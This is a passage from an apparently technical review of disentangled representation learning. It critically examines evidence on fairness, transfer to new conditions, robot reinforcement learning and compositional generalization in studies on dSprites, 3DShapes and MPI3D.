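FFVAE's advantage over beta-VAE and FactorVAE could come from its attribute labels, which those baselines lacked. The failure of another baseline, FFVAE with $\gamma=0$, is better evidence that separation matters, because that model had the labels and lacked only the independence penalty. When the sensitive attribute was size, which did not correlate with position, every model was accurate and fair.

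Communities & Crime contains real data on 1,994 neighbourhoods, and the task was to predict violent crime without depending on the share of Black residents, their average income or the share of residents who speak little English. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines at a given gap, but not for every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues think the attribute labels probably account for FFVAE's higher accuracy. Among the baselines, FactorVAE tended to do best, which they take as a sign that independent codes help.

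The CelebA task was to predict heavy make-up, with being chubby, wearing eyeglasses and being male as the sensitive attributes. Neither FFVAE nor beta-VAE was better in every case. FFVAE was more accurate at every size of gap when the sensitive group was men without eyeglasses, but it produced no solution with a small gap when the group was people who were neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses. Creager and colleagues also noticed that training the readouts on the means of the codes instead of random draws made them more accurate but much less fair. Some of the measured fairness may therefore have come from noise in the draws, which could have hidden information about the sensitive attributes that the encoder had failed to separate out.

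## Transfer to changed conditions

The experiments described so far mostly tested readouts on the same kind of images they were trained on. But conditions change in use, for example when a robot trained in simulation has to work from a real camera, or when a cube has a colour that never appeared in training. Separated codes might help because a change in one property would not affect the codes for the others. The evidence for this is fairly good when the encoder was trained on the new conditions and only the readout was not, but weak when neither was.

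### New values, new appearance and new correlations

As before, a process $g$ turns factor values $z$ into an image. Between training and use, $g$ can change, or the distribution of $z$ can change in one of two ways.

| Change | Example | Which part receives unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| New factor values | The training cubes were red, and now the cube is blue | The readout, and also the encoder if its own training images contained no blue cubes |
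| New appearance (a different $g$) | The training images were simulated, and now they come from a camera | Both, unless the encoder also learned from camera images |
| New correlations | Apples used to lie in red rooms, and now they lie in blue ones | The readout, and also the encoder if it learned from the same images |

Withholding some combinations of values completely is an extreme case of a changed correlation.

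Separation can help with new factor values even if the encoder handles them correctly. Suppose a readout learns to predict a cube's position $y$ from images of red cubes only, and let $s$ stand for colour, with $s=0$ for red. If the codes are $c_1=y+s$ and $c_2=s$, the readout learns to use $c_1$ alone as its prediction, since $c_2$ never varies in training. Its predictions for cubes with $s=1$ are then off by 1, even though $y$ could be recovered exactly as $c_1-c_2$. With separated codes, $c_1=y$, so the new colour doesn't affect the code that the readout uses.

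Codes rotated by 45 degrees are a special case, with $c_1=(y-s)/\sqrt2$ and $c_2=(y+s)/\sqrt2$. Ridge regression trained on red cubes gives the two codes equal weights, so colour cancels out and the prediction stays correct. A decision tree that splits only on $c_1$ would be off by 1. We therefore expect disentanglement scores to predict this kind of transfer better for trees than for readouts that can easily combine codes.

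When the appearance of the images changes, transfer depends mainly on the encoder. Separated codes could help if the encoder recorded the change, such as different lighting, in codes that the readout ignores. A disentanglement score computed on simulated images does not test whether the encoder does this.

When correlations change after training, separated codes make it easier to ignore a factor that was only coincidentally correlated with the target. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that should collect oranges and avoid apples, but in training sees oranges only in blue rooms and apples only in red ones. If the codes mix fruit with room, the agent will probably fail when the rooms are swapped. If fruit has its own code, the agent can learn a rule that depends only on fruit. However, a rule based on room colour would fit the training data equally well,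 so separation makes the right rule available but doesn't determine which rule the agent learns.

### Readouts trained on a single colour

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* tested several possible benefits of learning from pairs of images that share some factors, including transfer to new factor values. The study trained 6,000 encoders on such pairs with four methods, but the transfer test used only those trained with its main method, Ada-GVAE. This method does not require information about which factors a pair shares, or how many. For each code, it measures the difference between the encoder's output distributions for the two images. Codes with a small difference probably carry shared factors, so the method replaces both distributions with their average. The threshold is halfway between the smallest and the largest difference. If three codes differ by 0.1, 0.3 and 2.9,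 the threshold is 1.5, and the method averages the two images' distributions for each of the first two codes. The encoder then has to use the third code to store whatever changed between the images.

The theorem about scrambled factors does not apply to pairs, because they carry information that single images lack. The study proves that, under idealised conditions, a model that reproduces the distribution of the pairs must recover the true factors, apart from their order and a one-to-one, possibly nonlinear, transformation of each.

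In the transfer test, a readout of boosted trees learned to predict one factor, such as shape, from 10,000 examples. The training images all had the same value of a different factor, such as the color red, and the test images had every other value. The encoders had already learned from images with all the values, so the test values were new only to the readout. On dSprites, 3DShapes and MPI3D, higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher accuracy. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test set, though the two ranges overlapped considerably.

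Low reconstruction loss on the pairs also predicted success in this test, as it did for single-factor accuracy, fairness and reasoning. Here too, the more successful encoders may simply keep more information, which the transfer test did not control for.

### From simulated cubes to a real robot

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues tested what happens when the encoder also faces new conditions. They created a million simulated images of a robot finger with three joints beside a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. The images vary in seven factors: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. Almost half of the 2.9 billion combinations are impossible because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor, and this makes some factors correlated. The researchers also took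 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

They trained 1,080 encoders, half on single images and half on pairs that differed in exactly one factor. With the small networks common in earlier studies, no encoder captured all seven factors. The cube's rotation and the angle of the lowest joint were the hardest to capture, probably because they change few pixels. Even with a much larger network, only encoders trained on pairs fully separated the factors. Of these, 29% had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99.

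The encoders' training images contained cubes in eight of twelve colours. In the first test, OOD1 ("out of distribution"), readouts learned from one or four of these eight colours, then predicted the six factors other than colour for cubes in the rest of the eight. In the second, OOD2, readouts learned from all eight colours, and the test images showed either cubes in the four colours new to the encoder or the real robot.

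In OOD1, where the encoder had already seen the new colours, encoders with higher scores had lower prediction errors. The correlation was strong for boosted trees but mild for neural networks, which improved mainly when disentanglement was very high. Dittadi and colleagues attribute the difference to trees splitting on one code at a time. When the colours were also new to the encoder, the correlation for trees was weaker but still noticeable. On photographs of the real robot, it was minor at best. The paper's abstract calls disentanglement "a good predictor" of out-of-distribution performance, but this describes only the OOD1 results.

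Even the OOD1 correlation has other possible explanations. High DCI and MIG scores also correlated with higher accuracy on familiar colours, and Dittadi and colleagues did not adjust for that accuracy. Only encoders trained on pairs reached full disentanglement, so comparing high-scoring encoders with low-scoring ones partly compares two training methods.

Adding noise to the encoder's training images significantly reduced errors in OOD2 but had no effect in OOD1, where the encoder doesn't need to generalize. Readouts from encoders trained with noise located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis. Making the encoder robust therefore helped more with the change from simulation to camera than separating its codes did.

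The codes sometimes remain informative when the images change in appearance. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) applied encoders trained on one synthetic image set to another. Most factors that the two sets shared remained readable, with orientation as an exception. Without further training, an encoder trained on coloured dSprites allowed a classifier to recognise the floor and wall colours of 3DShapes from a single code. But floors and walls fill a large part of each 3DShapes image, so their colours may be easy to read from many encoders, disentangled or not.

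### Changed correlations

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, studied encoders that learn from correlated factors. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a method that pushes codes to be independent works against the data. Roth and colleagues require only that every combination of code values be possible, however rare. Their penalty, HFS, compares the combinations that occur in a batch of images with those that could occur:

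$$\sum_{i<j}\ \max_{(a,b)\in C_i\times C_j}\ \min_{(a',b')\in C_{ij}} \lVert (a,b)-(a',b')\rVert.$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of values that code $i$ takes in the batch, and $C_{ij}$ is the set of pairs of values that codes $i$ and $j$ take together. Suppose two codes take only the pairs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The pairs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ are missing, and each is at distance 1 from the nearest pair that occurs, so the penalty is 1. If each missing pair occurs just once, the penalty falls to 0, although the codes may still be strongly correlated.

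The table gives median DCI disentanglement on 3DShapes, in percent. Roth and colleagues trained the encoders on images with the stated correlations and computed the scores on images without correlations.

| Correlated factors in training | beta-VAE | beta-VAE with HFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor with all the others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

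HFS raised the score in every row, but strong correlations still lowered it considerably. The gains were smaller on MPI3D, for example from 25.6 to 32.8 without correlations.

Roth and colleagues tested whether better disentanglement also helped later tasks by varying the correlations in both the training and the test images of 3DShapes. Boosted trees then learned to predict the factors from the codes of the new images. Because the trees can adapt to the new correlations, the experiment tests whether the encoder has kept the factors readable. HFS made little difference when the correlations changed slightly, but it helped more when they changed a lot. It also helped more when labels were scarce. Without correlations, the relative gain in accuracy rose from 4% with many labelled images to 45% with few.

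The disentanglement score and accuracy rose together when Roth and colleagues added HFS, though their main results do not include a direct correlation between the two across encoders. Adding HFS is closer to an experiment on disentanglement than ranking finished encoders is, but it may have changed more than how well the codes separate the factors. A strong beta-VAE penalty discards information, and HFS can replace some or all of that penalty. On MPI3D, the best setting with HFS removed it entirely. If something similar happened on 3DShapes, the codes may also have become more informative, which would improve accuracy even without better separation.

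### DARLA's claim for reinforcement learning

The readouts above only predict factors, whereas a reinforcement learning policy chooses actions and must learn from rewards which properties of the scene matter. DARLA, an early and influential paper, claimed that disentangled codes help such policies transfer. It first trains an encoder on unlabelled images and freezes it, then trains a policy on the resulting codes. Finally, it tests the policy in changed conditions without further training.

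One test used a three-dimensional game in which the agent earned a point for collecting a can and lost one for collecting a hat. The encoder was trained on every object in both a green and a pink room, but the policy was trained with hats and cans only in the green room. The test then put them in the pink room. In other tests, a robot arm had to reach for an object, either in simulation with new object colours and camera angles or in the real world.

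In most cases, agents with a disentangled encoder transferred significantly better than agents with an entangled beta-VAE or a plain denoising autoencoder. Higgins and colleagues report the median gain over standard agents as a "270.3% improvement" in one place and as 2.7 times in another. The two figures are inconsistent, since a 270.3% improvement would be 3.7 times the original performance.

Higgins and colleagues argue that extra information cannot explain the gain, because the disentangled encoder kept less information than the entangled one. In the robot-arm tests, it used 8 of its 32 codes, while the entangled encoder used all 32. But losing information can itself help transfer if a policy would otherwise overfit to the lost details. The two beta-VAEs differed in penalty strength (175 versus 1 for the robot arm), which affects both compression and disentanglement, so the comparison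 cannot separate their effects.

They also trained encoders with different penalty strengths and found a correlation of 0.6 between disentanglement and performance in the pink room. However, their disentanglement score was the accuracy of a linear model trained to recognise rooms and objects in some room-object pairs and tested on other pairs. It therefore measured generalization to new pairs, which is very close to what the agent had to do. It also cannot distinguish separated codes from rotated ones, because a linear model can use either.

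The same is true of the agent behind this correlation. It looked up the most similar situations in its memory and chose the action that had worked best in them. Rotating the codes does not change the Euclidean distances between them, so if the agent used this standard measure, it would do just as well on rotated codes. The correlation of 0.6 is therefore evidence for codes that a simple readout can use on new combinations, but we can learn little from it about whether each factor needs its own code.

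### Eleven thousand robot policies

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) tested the claim on a much larger scale, using the robot finger. They trained 240 encoders, half of them on image pairs, and 11,520 policies, some to reach a cube and others to push it to a target. They trained every policy in simulation, with cubes of four colours. They then tested the policies with four colours used to train only the encoder, with colours new to both the encoder and the policy, with a sphere in place of the cube, and on the real robot.

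When the encoder had already seen the new colours, some disentanglement scores correlated weakly with performance at reaching. When it had not seen them, no score correlated significantly with performance on either task. Träuble and colleagues adjusted performance for how accurately a small neural network could predict the factors from the codes, and the weak correlations disappeared. They concluded that disentanglement in itself does not seem useful for generalization in these tasks.

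Like the adjustment by Nai and colleagues, this one corrects only one of the two quantities, in this case performance, which makes the remaining correlation look smaller. But the correlations were weak even before the adjustment, so the adjustment could have hidden at most a small benefit.

Träuble and colleagues tested whether policies benefit from separate codes only when encouraged to use few of them. They repeated all the training runs with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights in the policy's first layer. The penalty generally improved transfer, but the improvement had no clear link with disentanglement. This counts against the idea that the neural-network policies merely lacked a reason to use separate codes.

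The scores may also average over factors that matter little to the policies. The policies received the finger's joint angles directly and needed the image only to find the cube, but a DCI score over all seven factors includes how well the joint angles are separated. A score for how well cube position and colour are separated might have predicted transfer better.

Generalization scores were the best predictors. To compute one, Träuble and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict the factors from the codes, then measured their error on images with the same kind of change that the policies would face. These scores correlated significantly with performance under the corresponding change, most strongly when the encoder had not seen the new conditions either. They require some labelled images from the new conditions, but they take little computation. Training a policy to reach the cube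 took about 1,000 times as much computation as training the small networks, and training one to push the cube took ten times as much as training one to reach it.

The generalization scores also predicted performance on the real robot. Across 960 policies trained in simulation, those whose encoders had a high score on real photographs tended to be better at reaching a real red cube. Träuble and colleagues then selected 50 policies with high scores and tested them on green and blue cubes without further training. About 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. As in the earlier study by Dittadi and colleagues, training the encoder with noise improved transfer to the real robot.

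Some transfer succeeded without any selection. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, every policy tested came within 5 cm of the sphere on average, although no encoder had been trained on spheres. Reaching requires only the object's position, so an encoder that locates the sphere correctly suffices even if it has no suitable code for the shape.

### Robot learning in 2025 and 2026

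*Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) notes that the representations robots learn can still be sensitive to lighting, cluttered backgrounds and visual distractors. It adds that transfer depends on more than vision, because a change can also affect which actions are possible and how the world responds to them. Training on large and varied data does not reliably solve the visual problem. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested pretrained image encoders in unfamiliar conditions, and only one performed well in both test domains.

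Several recent systems separate a few broad parts of the scene instead of giving each factor its own code. *ManiVID-3D* (2025) separates features that depend on the camera's viewpoint from those that do not, so that a policy can keep working when the camera moves. *Disentangled Object-Centric Image Representation for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) separates the robot from its surroundings and reports better generalization to new objects. *DETACH* (2025) uses one encoder for the environment and another for the robot's own state, and states that methods that separate fixed factors are poorly suited to long tasks. In all three, the designers choose the separation to match a change they expect. Success would support that choice but would not show that a higher DCI or MIG score improves transfer in general.

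*Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation* (2025) addresses the case that earlier studies found hardest, in which the encoder receives unfamiliar images. It combines disentangled codes with an associative memory, which replaces unfamiliar code values with familiar ones before the policy uses them. This step changes almost nothing when the images are familiar. The paper argues that the memory needs no training of its own because the codes are disentangled. In principle, disentanglement lets the memory correct an unfamiliar colour without changing the position. However, replacing a new colour with a familiar one is harmless only if the task doesn't depend on the colour, such as reaching for an object. It would cause errors in a task that depends on recognising the new colour.

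## Unseen combinations of familiar factor values

Compositional generalization is correct performance on new combinations of familiar values. It is the benefit most closely tied to the idea of disentanglement, but the evidence that disentanglement provides it is contradictory. Reported correlations between disentanglement scores and success range from negative to 0.85. The studies differ in which combinations they withhold from training and in whether the model has to draw the new combination or recognize it.

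### Element, range and extrapolation tests

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) distinguish three tests by which images they withhold from training. Recombination-to-element withholds one small set of combinations, defined by the values of every factor. Recombination-to-range withholds every image with chosen values of some factors, whatever the values of the others. Extrapolation withholds part of a factor's range, so the test images contain values the model has never seen.

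| Test | Images withheld from dSprites | Share of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | Small ellipses in one corner, turned by 120 to 240 degrees | One of 243 cells, about 0.4% |
| Recombination-to-range | Every square in the right half | About a sixth |
| Extrapolation | Every shape in the right half | About half |

The number 243 comes from dividing each of the five factors' ranges into three parts ($3^5=243$). The element test on 3DShapes withholds fewer than 200 of the 480,000 images.

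A model can pass the element test without separating any factors. For each withheld ellipse, the training set contains a somewhat larger ellipse in the same place and at the same angle. The two images share most of their pixels, so a model that treats similar images alike will be nearly right. In the range test, a square at the right edge is half the position range away from the nearest training squares. The training images that look most like it are ellipses and hearts in the same place, so a model that relies on similarity gets the shape wrong.

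*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* gives another reason why the element test is easy. Suppose an encoder uses one joint code for shape and size, and the training set lacks only small blue cubes. The encoder has seen small cubes in other colours, so the joint code works, and it would fail only if the training set contained no small cubes. A range test that specifies two factors withholds every example with such a pair of values, while an element test withholds only a combination of all the factors.

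Separating the factors in a model's code gives little reason to expect it to extrapolate well, because its code for position, for example, would have to take values that it never took in training. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) trained more than 2,000 models for *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* and found that the models' predictions tended to be closer to the training average than the true values were.

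### Drawing the missing images

Early papers on disentangling autoencoders reported success with new combinations. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) claimed that such models generalize beyond their training distribution. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), Esmaeili, Wu and colleagues removed certain combinations, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, from a collection of handwritten digits and retrained their model. It could still reconstruct the combinations they had removed. *SCAN* (2017) linked words to disentangled codes and generated images of new combinations from descriptions, such as a room with white walls, a pink floor and a blue ceiling.

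These results show that a disentangled model can sometimes produce new combinations. However, Montero and colleagues point out that Esmaeili and colleagues did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled autoencoder might have done just as well. They also find it unclear what *SCAN* withheld from training. It may have withheld as little as an element test does. Withholding all thick 7s is technically a range test, but an easy one, because a thick 7 covers most of the same pixels as a medium one.

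To compare different degrees of disentanglement, Montero and colleagues trained an ordinary variational autoencoder, two beta-VAEs and three FactorVAEs for each test, then used them to reconstruct the withheld images. A seventh model had no encoder, and its decoder received the true factor values, so its codes were perfectly disentangled.

All the models passed the element test. The entangled ones tended to reconstruct the images better, while the beta-VAE with the strongest penalty often drew small ellipses as circles. In the range test on dSprites, every model failed to draw squares on the right. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there.

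In the range test on 3DShapes, the training data had no oblong objects in half of the colours. The models usually replaced the missing combination of shape and colour with one from training. They did better on cyan oblong objects than on magenta ones. Cyan is close to green, which they had seen on oblong objects in training, so this again suggests that they relied on similarity.

The decoder given the true factors had a lower reconstruction error than the other models, but it also failed to draw the missing combinations. So perfectly separated codes were not enough for this decoder. Montero and colleagues also tried deeper decoders, which did not help.

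The same codes can be enough for a different task. Schott and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the true factor values from those same values, and it explained at least 99% of their variance on every test, including new combinations. This network only has to copy its input, whereas a decoder has to learn how the factors jointly determine each pixel.

Montero and colleagues found no relation between disentanglement and success in the trained models, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained three seeds per setting and reported only the most disentangled run. This is the most favorable test of whether disentanglement is sufficient, but it leaves only six trained models per test. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. They also computed the disentanglement score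 from training images only.

One of Montero and colleagues' range tests is hard to interpret. They withheld squares rotated by more than 90 degrees and report results very similar to those for squares on the right. But a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the withheld images were nearly identical to training images. An autoencoder given only the pixels should have reconstructed them well.

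### A task that requires combining factors

Training a decoder to reconstruct images may do little to make it use the factors separately, so Montero and colleagues designed a task that requires recombining them. The model receives two dSprites images and an instruction that names one factor, and must redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. For example, if the first image shows a heart on the left, the second shows a square on the right, and the instruction is "shape", the correct output is a square on the left.

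The same encoder processes both images. A linear layer then combines their codes with the instruction, and the decoder generates the resulting image. The table gives the DCI-based disentanglement score and the reconstruction error (negative log-likelihood) for one model per test.

| Test | Disentanglement score | Error on training images | Error on withheld images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
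| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The task led to high scores, even though the model used only the penalty of an ordinary variational autoencoder. The model passed the element test with a few exceptions. Its error in that test was lower on the withheld images than on the training images, probably because the withheld ellipses were small, leaving fewer pixels to get wrong. In the range test, the model again confused shapes.

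The three models in the table were trained on different images and were tested on tasks of different difficulty, so the table doesn't show that a score of 0.96 leads to success and a score of 0.71 to failure. The model with a score of 0.82 also had a far larger error than the one with 0.71.

### Reading factors after training on a tenth of the combinations

A model may fail to draw a new combination even if its encoder represents it correctly. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested encoders without their decoders. They trained the encoders on a random 10% of the images in dSprites or MPI3D, then trained linear readouts on 500 labelled images from that 10%. They tested how well the readouts predicted the factors of images from the remaining 90%.

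Training on a random tenth of the images leaves little data, but the new combinations are less unusual than in a range test. After Xu and colleagues restricted the angles to a quarter turn, dSprites had 184,320 images, 180 for each of its 1,024 positions. A random tenth contains about 18 images of each position, and other pairs of factor values are even more common. Every pair almost certainly appears in training, so an encoder with joint codes for pairs of factors could still succeed.

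Increasing the penalty weight $\beta$ in a beta-VAE or beta-TCVAE made generalization worse. In most cases the best setting was $\beta=0$, which removes the penalty. The readouts worked better on features from the layers just before or after the codes than on the codes. When $\beta$ was large, the layer before the codes worked best.

Xu and colleagues also computed SAP, DCI, MIG and the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how little a code changes when other factors change. On dSprites, none of the four scores correlated positively with generalization at any of the three layers, and some correlations were negative. A higher $\beta$ generally came with higher scores, though less so on MPI3D.

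Information lost under a strong penalty could explain much of this, because activations in the layer before the codes have not yet passed through the bottleneck. That layer is probably also much wider than the ten codes, which helps a linear readout. Lost information is a weaker explanation for beta-TCVAE, because its $\beta$ does not directly penalise information. However, a strong penalty on dependence between the codes could still lead the encoder to drop a factor.

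Separated codes also give linear readouts no advantage. This would help explain a zero correlation but not a negative one, and it cannot be the whole explanation because the main findings were the same with boosted trees.

### Messages instead of separate codes

In the same study, a different kind of autoencoder generalized better. In this model, a "speaker" network turns the image into a message of up to 8, 10 or 12 symbols, and a "listener" network reconstructs the image from the message. Researchers call this code an emergent language because the meanings of the symbols develop during training.

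Linear readouts worked poorly on the messages but well on the features the listener computed from them. On dSprites with 100 or 500 labels, these features did better than any layer of the beta-VAE or beta-TCVAE with $\beta=0$. On MPI3D, their advantage grew when Xu and colleagues trained the encoders on only 5% of the images.

The networks did not learn to use one symbol per factor, although a message of seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could have described every image in MPI3D that way. They generalized better when they could send more bits than such a language requires. Topographic similarity, the usual measure of compositionality in messages, is the degree to which similar inputs get similar messages. Its rank correlation with generalization was below 0.5 on both data sets.

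Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found a closer link with a measure adapted from disentanglement research. This measure, positional disentanglement, is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute of the input. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) notes that it assumes a fixed order of symbols, and that a second version avoids this by counting symbols.

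Languages with high positional disentanglement were very likely to generalize. But according to Xu and colleagues' summary of the study, languages could generalize regardless of their topographic similarity if the inputs were varied enough. High positional disentanglement was therefore nearly sufficient for generalization in these experiments, but compositionality was not necessary. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) also rejects a general link between compositionality and generalization. These languages described simple lists of attributes, so the networks did not have to extract the factors from pixels.

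### Two studies that found positive correlations

Schott and colleagues tested 17 methods on dSprites, 3DShapes, MPI3D and a set of artificial celebrity portraits, training on about 30% of the images. In the composition test, they withheld a corner of the space of factor combinations, so each test image had at least two factors in a combination missing from training. The methods largely generalized to new combinations on 3DShapes. Performance fell only slightly on the portraits but sharply on MPI3D.

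That success is consistent with the failures Montero and colleagues reported, because Schott and colleagues never withheld combinations that involved shape, which has no natural order. Most of the remaining factors in 3DShapes are colours of surfaces that stay in roughly the same place, so a network can read each colour from a fixed part of the image.

Four of the 17 methods were designed for disentanglement. Across their encoders, DCI disentanglement correlated with how well a neural network could predict the factors (correlation 0.63, rank correlation 0.67). The correlation varied between data sets and tests, and it was not significant for new combinations on 3DShapes ($p=0.14$). The disentangling methods were less accurate on the unfamiliar images than networks trained directly on the labels.

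Schott and colleagues computed the DCI score on the test images as well as the training images. The score therefore covers the withheld images, but it also overlaps with the outcome. If an encoder gives the wrong codes to images with new combinations, both the score and the readout's accuracy will usually fall. Their correlation therefore does not show that a score computed without the new combinations would have predicted success.

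In a range test, Mahon and colleagues picked one shape and one size, withheld every image with both, and trained the encoder on the rest. They then trained a small neural network to predict the two factors from the encoder's codes. They did this for five combinations on dSprites, eight on 3DShapes and six on MPI3D. They also ran an ordinary test, in which they withheld images at random. The table gives the average accuracy on 3DShapes in percent, adjusted so that guessing scores 0.

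| Method | Shape, ordinary test | Size, ordinary test | Shape, new combinations | Size, new combinations | Both, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 96.3 | 96.9 | 33.0 | 67.7 | 14.8 |
| beta-TCVAE | 96.5 | 96.8 | 29.4 | 77.5 | 17.7 |
| FactorVAE | 89.5 | 95.7 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| PartedVAE | 93.5 | 95.9 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 76.7 | 94.2 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 30.3 |
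| WeakDE, some labels | 96.5 | 96.9 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| MTD, all labels | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Every method did much worse on new combinations. MTD learned from labels for all the factors and was perfect on the ordinary test, but it did no better than chance at recognising both factors in new combinations. On dSprites and MPI3D, almost every method was at chance for both factors together, though some still recognised one of the two. For example, the beta-VAE on MPI3D recognised shape in new combinations with 89.0% accuracy but size with only 3.7%.

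The readout itself could cause the errors on unseen combinations. If its training data contain no small cubes, it may learn to treat smallness as evidence against a cube, even when size and shape are encoded separately. Mahon and colleagues argue against this explanation because linear readouts, which could not learn such a rule precisely, generally did even worse. But a linear readout can learn a rough version of the rule, so their result does not rule the explanation out.

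Despite the low accuracies, all the scores they tested correlated positively with success.

| Score | All three data sets | 3DShapes only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron classification | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Neuron knockout | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| MIG | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| DCI disentanglement (D) | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| DCI completeness (C) | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| DCI informativeness (I) | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.73 |
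| IRS | 0.11 | 0.67 |

Mahon and colleagues say that this contradicts Montero and colleagues, whose measure depends on the quality of the decoder as well as the encoder. The two studies disagree about whether disentanglement correlates with compositional generalization. But both found that models generally fail when a combination of two values never appears in training. Even if there is a correlation among these mostly unsuccessful models, a high disentanglement score isn't enough for a model to succeed.

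On 3DShapes, informativeness predicts success better than the D of DCI does. Mahon and colleagues did not adjust the other correlations for it.

The highest correlation also depends heavily on one questionable result. The partly labelled PartedVAE has an adjusted shape score of 0, which, with four possible shapes, means that its readout predicted the correct shape at most 25% of the time. It therefore could not have predicted both shape and size correctly more than 25% of the time, yet its adjusted joint score is 30.3. At least one of the two scores must be wrong, unless they came from different readouts.

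The partly labelled version of PartedVAE has both the highest joint accuracy and the highest single-neuron classification score. Across the six methods for which Mahon and colleagues report the classification score, the published 3DShapes averages of the two measures correlate at 0.90. Without this version, the correlation drops to 0.67, which is not significant with only five methods.

### Separate networks for separate factors

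The largest recent test, from November 2025, suggests that separation can help when it is part of a network's design. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* used factor labels to train more than 5,000 models on six image sets. It varied how closely the test combinations resembled the training combinations but kept the training set the same size. In the hardest compositional test, some test images shared at most one labelled factor value with any training image.

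On dSprites and 3DShapes, most models were almost perfect when the test images could share at least two labelled values with a training image, but struggled in the hardest test. This supports the view that success on an element test is weak evidence that a model has separated the factors. On other image sets the difference was smaller, and some models had trouble even with the easier combinations.

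Networks with an independent sub-network for each factor were on average 21 percentage points more accurate than the best type of single network. They also had up to seven times as many parameters, which could contribute to the gain. The study therefore tested a smaller version, in which each factor has its own first layer and output but shares the layers in between. This version adds at most 16% more parameters to an ordinary ResNet-18 network but was still more accurate by an average of 23 percentage points, so extra capacity is unlikely to be the main reason for the gain.

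| Image set | ResNet-18 | Separate first layers and outputs | Separate sub-networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| I-RAVEN (reasoning puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR (scenes with simple objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

However, these networks need labels for every factor. The study also compared designs rather than disentanglement scores, so it does not show that a higher DCI or MIG would predict the gain. Even separate sub-networks got more than a quarter of the new combinations wrong on MPI3D. Some pairs of factors, such as shape and size, were consistently harder than others. Montero and colleagues also reported this pattern in 2022, and it may arise because such factors jointly determine the same pixels.

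## Why separated codes can still fail on new combinations

Models have more trouble with new combinations of factors that affect the same pixels, such as shape and position, than with new combinations of factors such as floor and wall colour, which affect different pixels. This is partly because training examples determine the output for a new combination only when there is a rule for how the factors combine, and separating the codes does not provide that rule.

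### Three cells of a two-by-two table

Take two factors, $a$ and $b$, each either 0 or 1, and leave the combination $(1,1)$ out of training. If the output is a sum of one term per factor, the other three cells of the table fix the missing one:

$$f(1,1)=f(1,0)+f(0,1)-f(0,0).$$

If $f$ is additive, with $f(0,0)=2$, $f(1,0)=3$ and $f(0,1)=5$, the missing value $f(1,1)$ must be 6. With an interaction term, the function becomes $f(a,b)=2+a+3b+w\,ab$. The product $ab$ is zero in all three training combinations, so every value of $w$ fits the training data perfectly, and $f(1,1)=6+w$ could be any number. The codes here are the factors themselves, so better separation cannot help.

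The same thing happens with pixels. For example, a strip of four pixels might show either a dot (one pixel) or a bar (two pixels), on the left or on the right.

| Shape | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Dot | 1000 | 0010 |
| Bar | 1100 | withheld |

The formula gives $1100+0010-1000=0110$, but the correct image is 0011. The bar's second pixel stays where it was when the bar was on the left. If the first two pixels instead showed the wall colour and the last two the floor colour, the formula would be right, because each pixel would depend on only one factor. For example, $1100+0011-0000=1111$.

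A different rule can solve the problem with the bar. A model that draws the shape first and then shifts it by two pixels gets 0011. Similarly, if the factors multiply, three nonzero cells are again enough to determine the fourth, since $f(1,1)=f(1,0)\,f(0,1)/f(0,0)$. A model can therefore combine interacting factors if it learns the right rule, but several rules may fit the training data equally well.

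### Encoders that misplace new combinations

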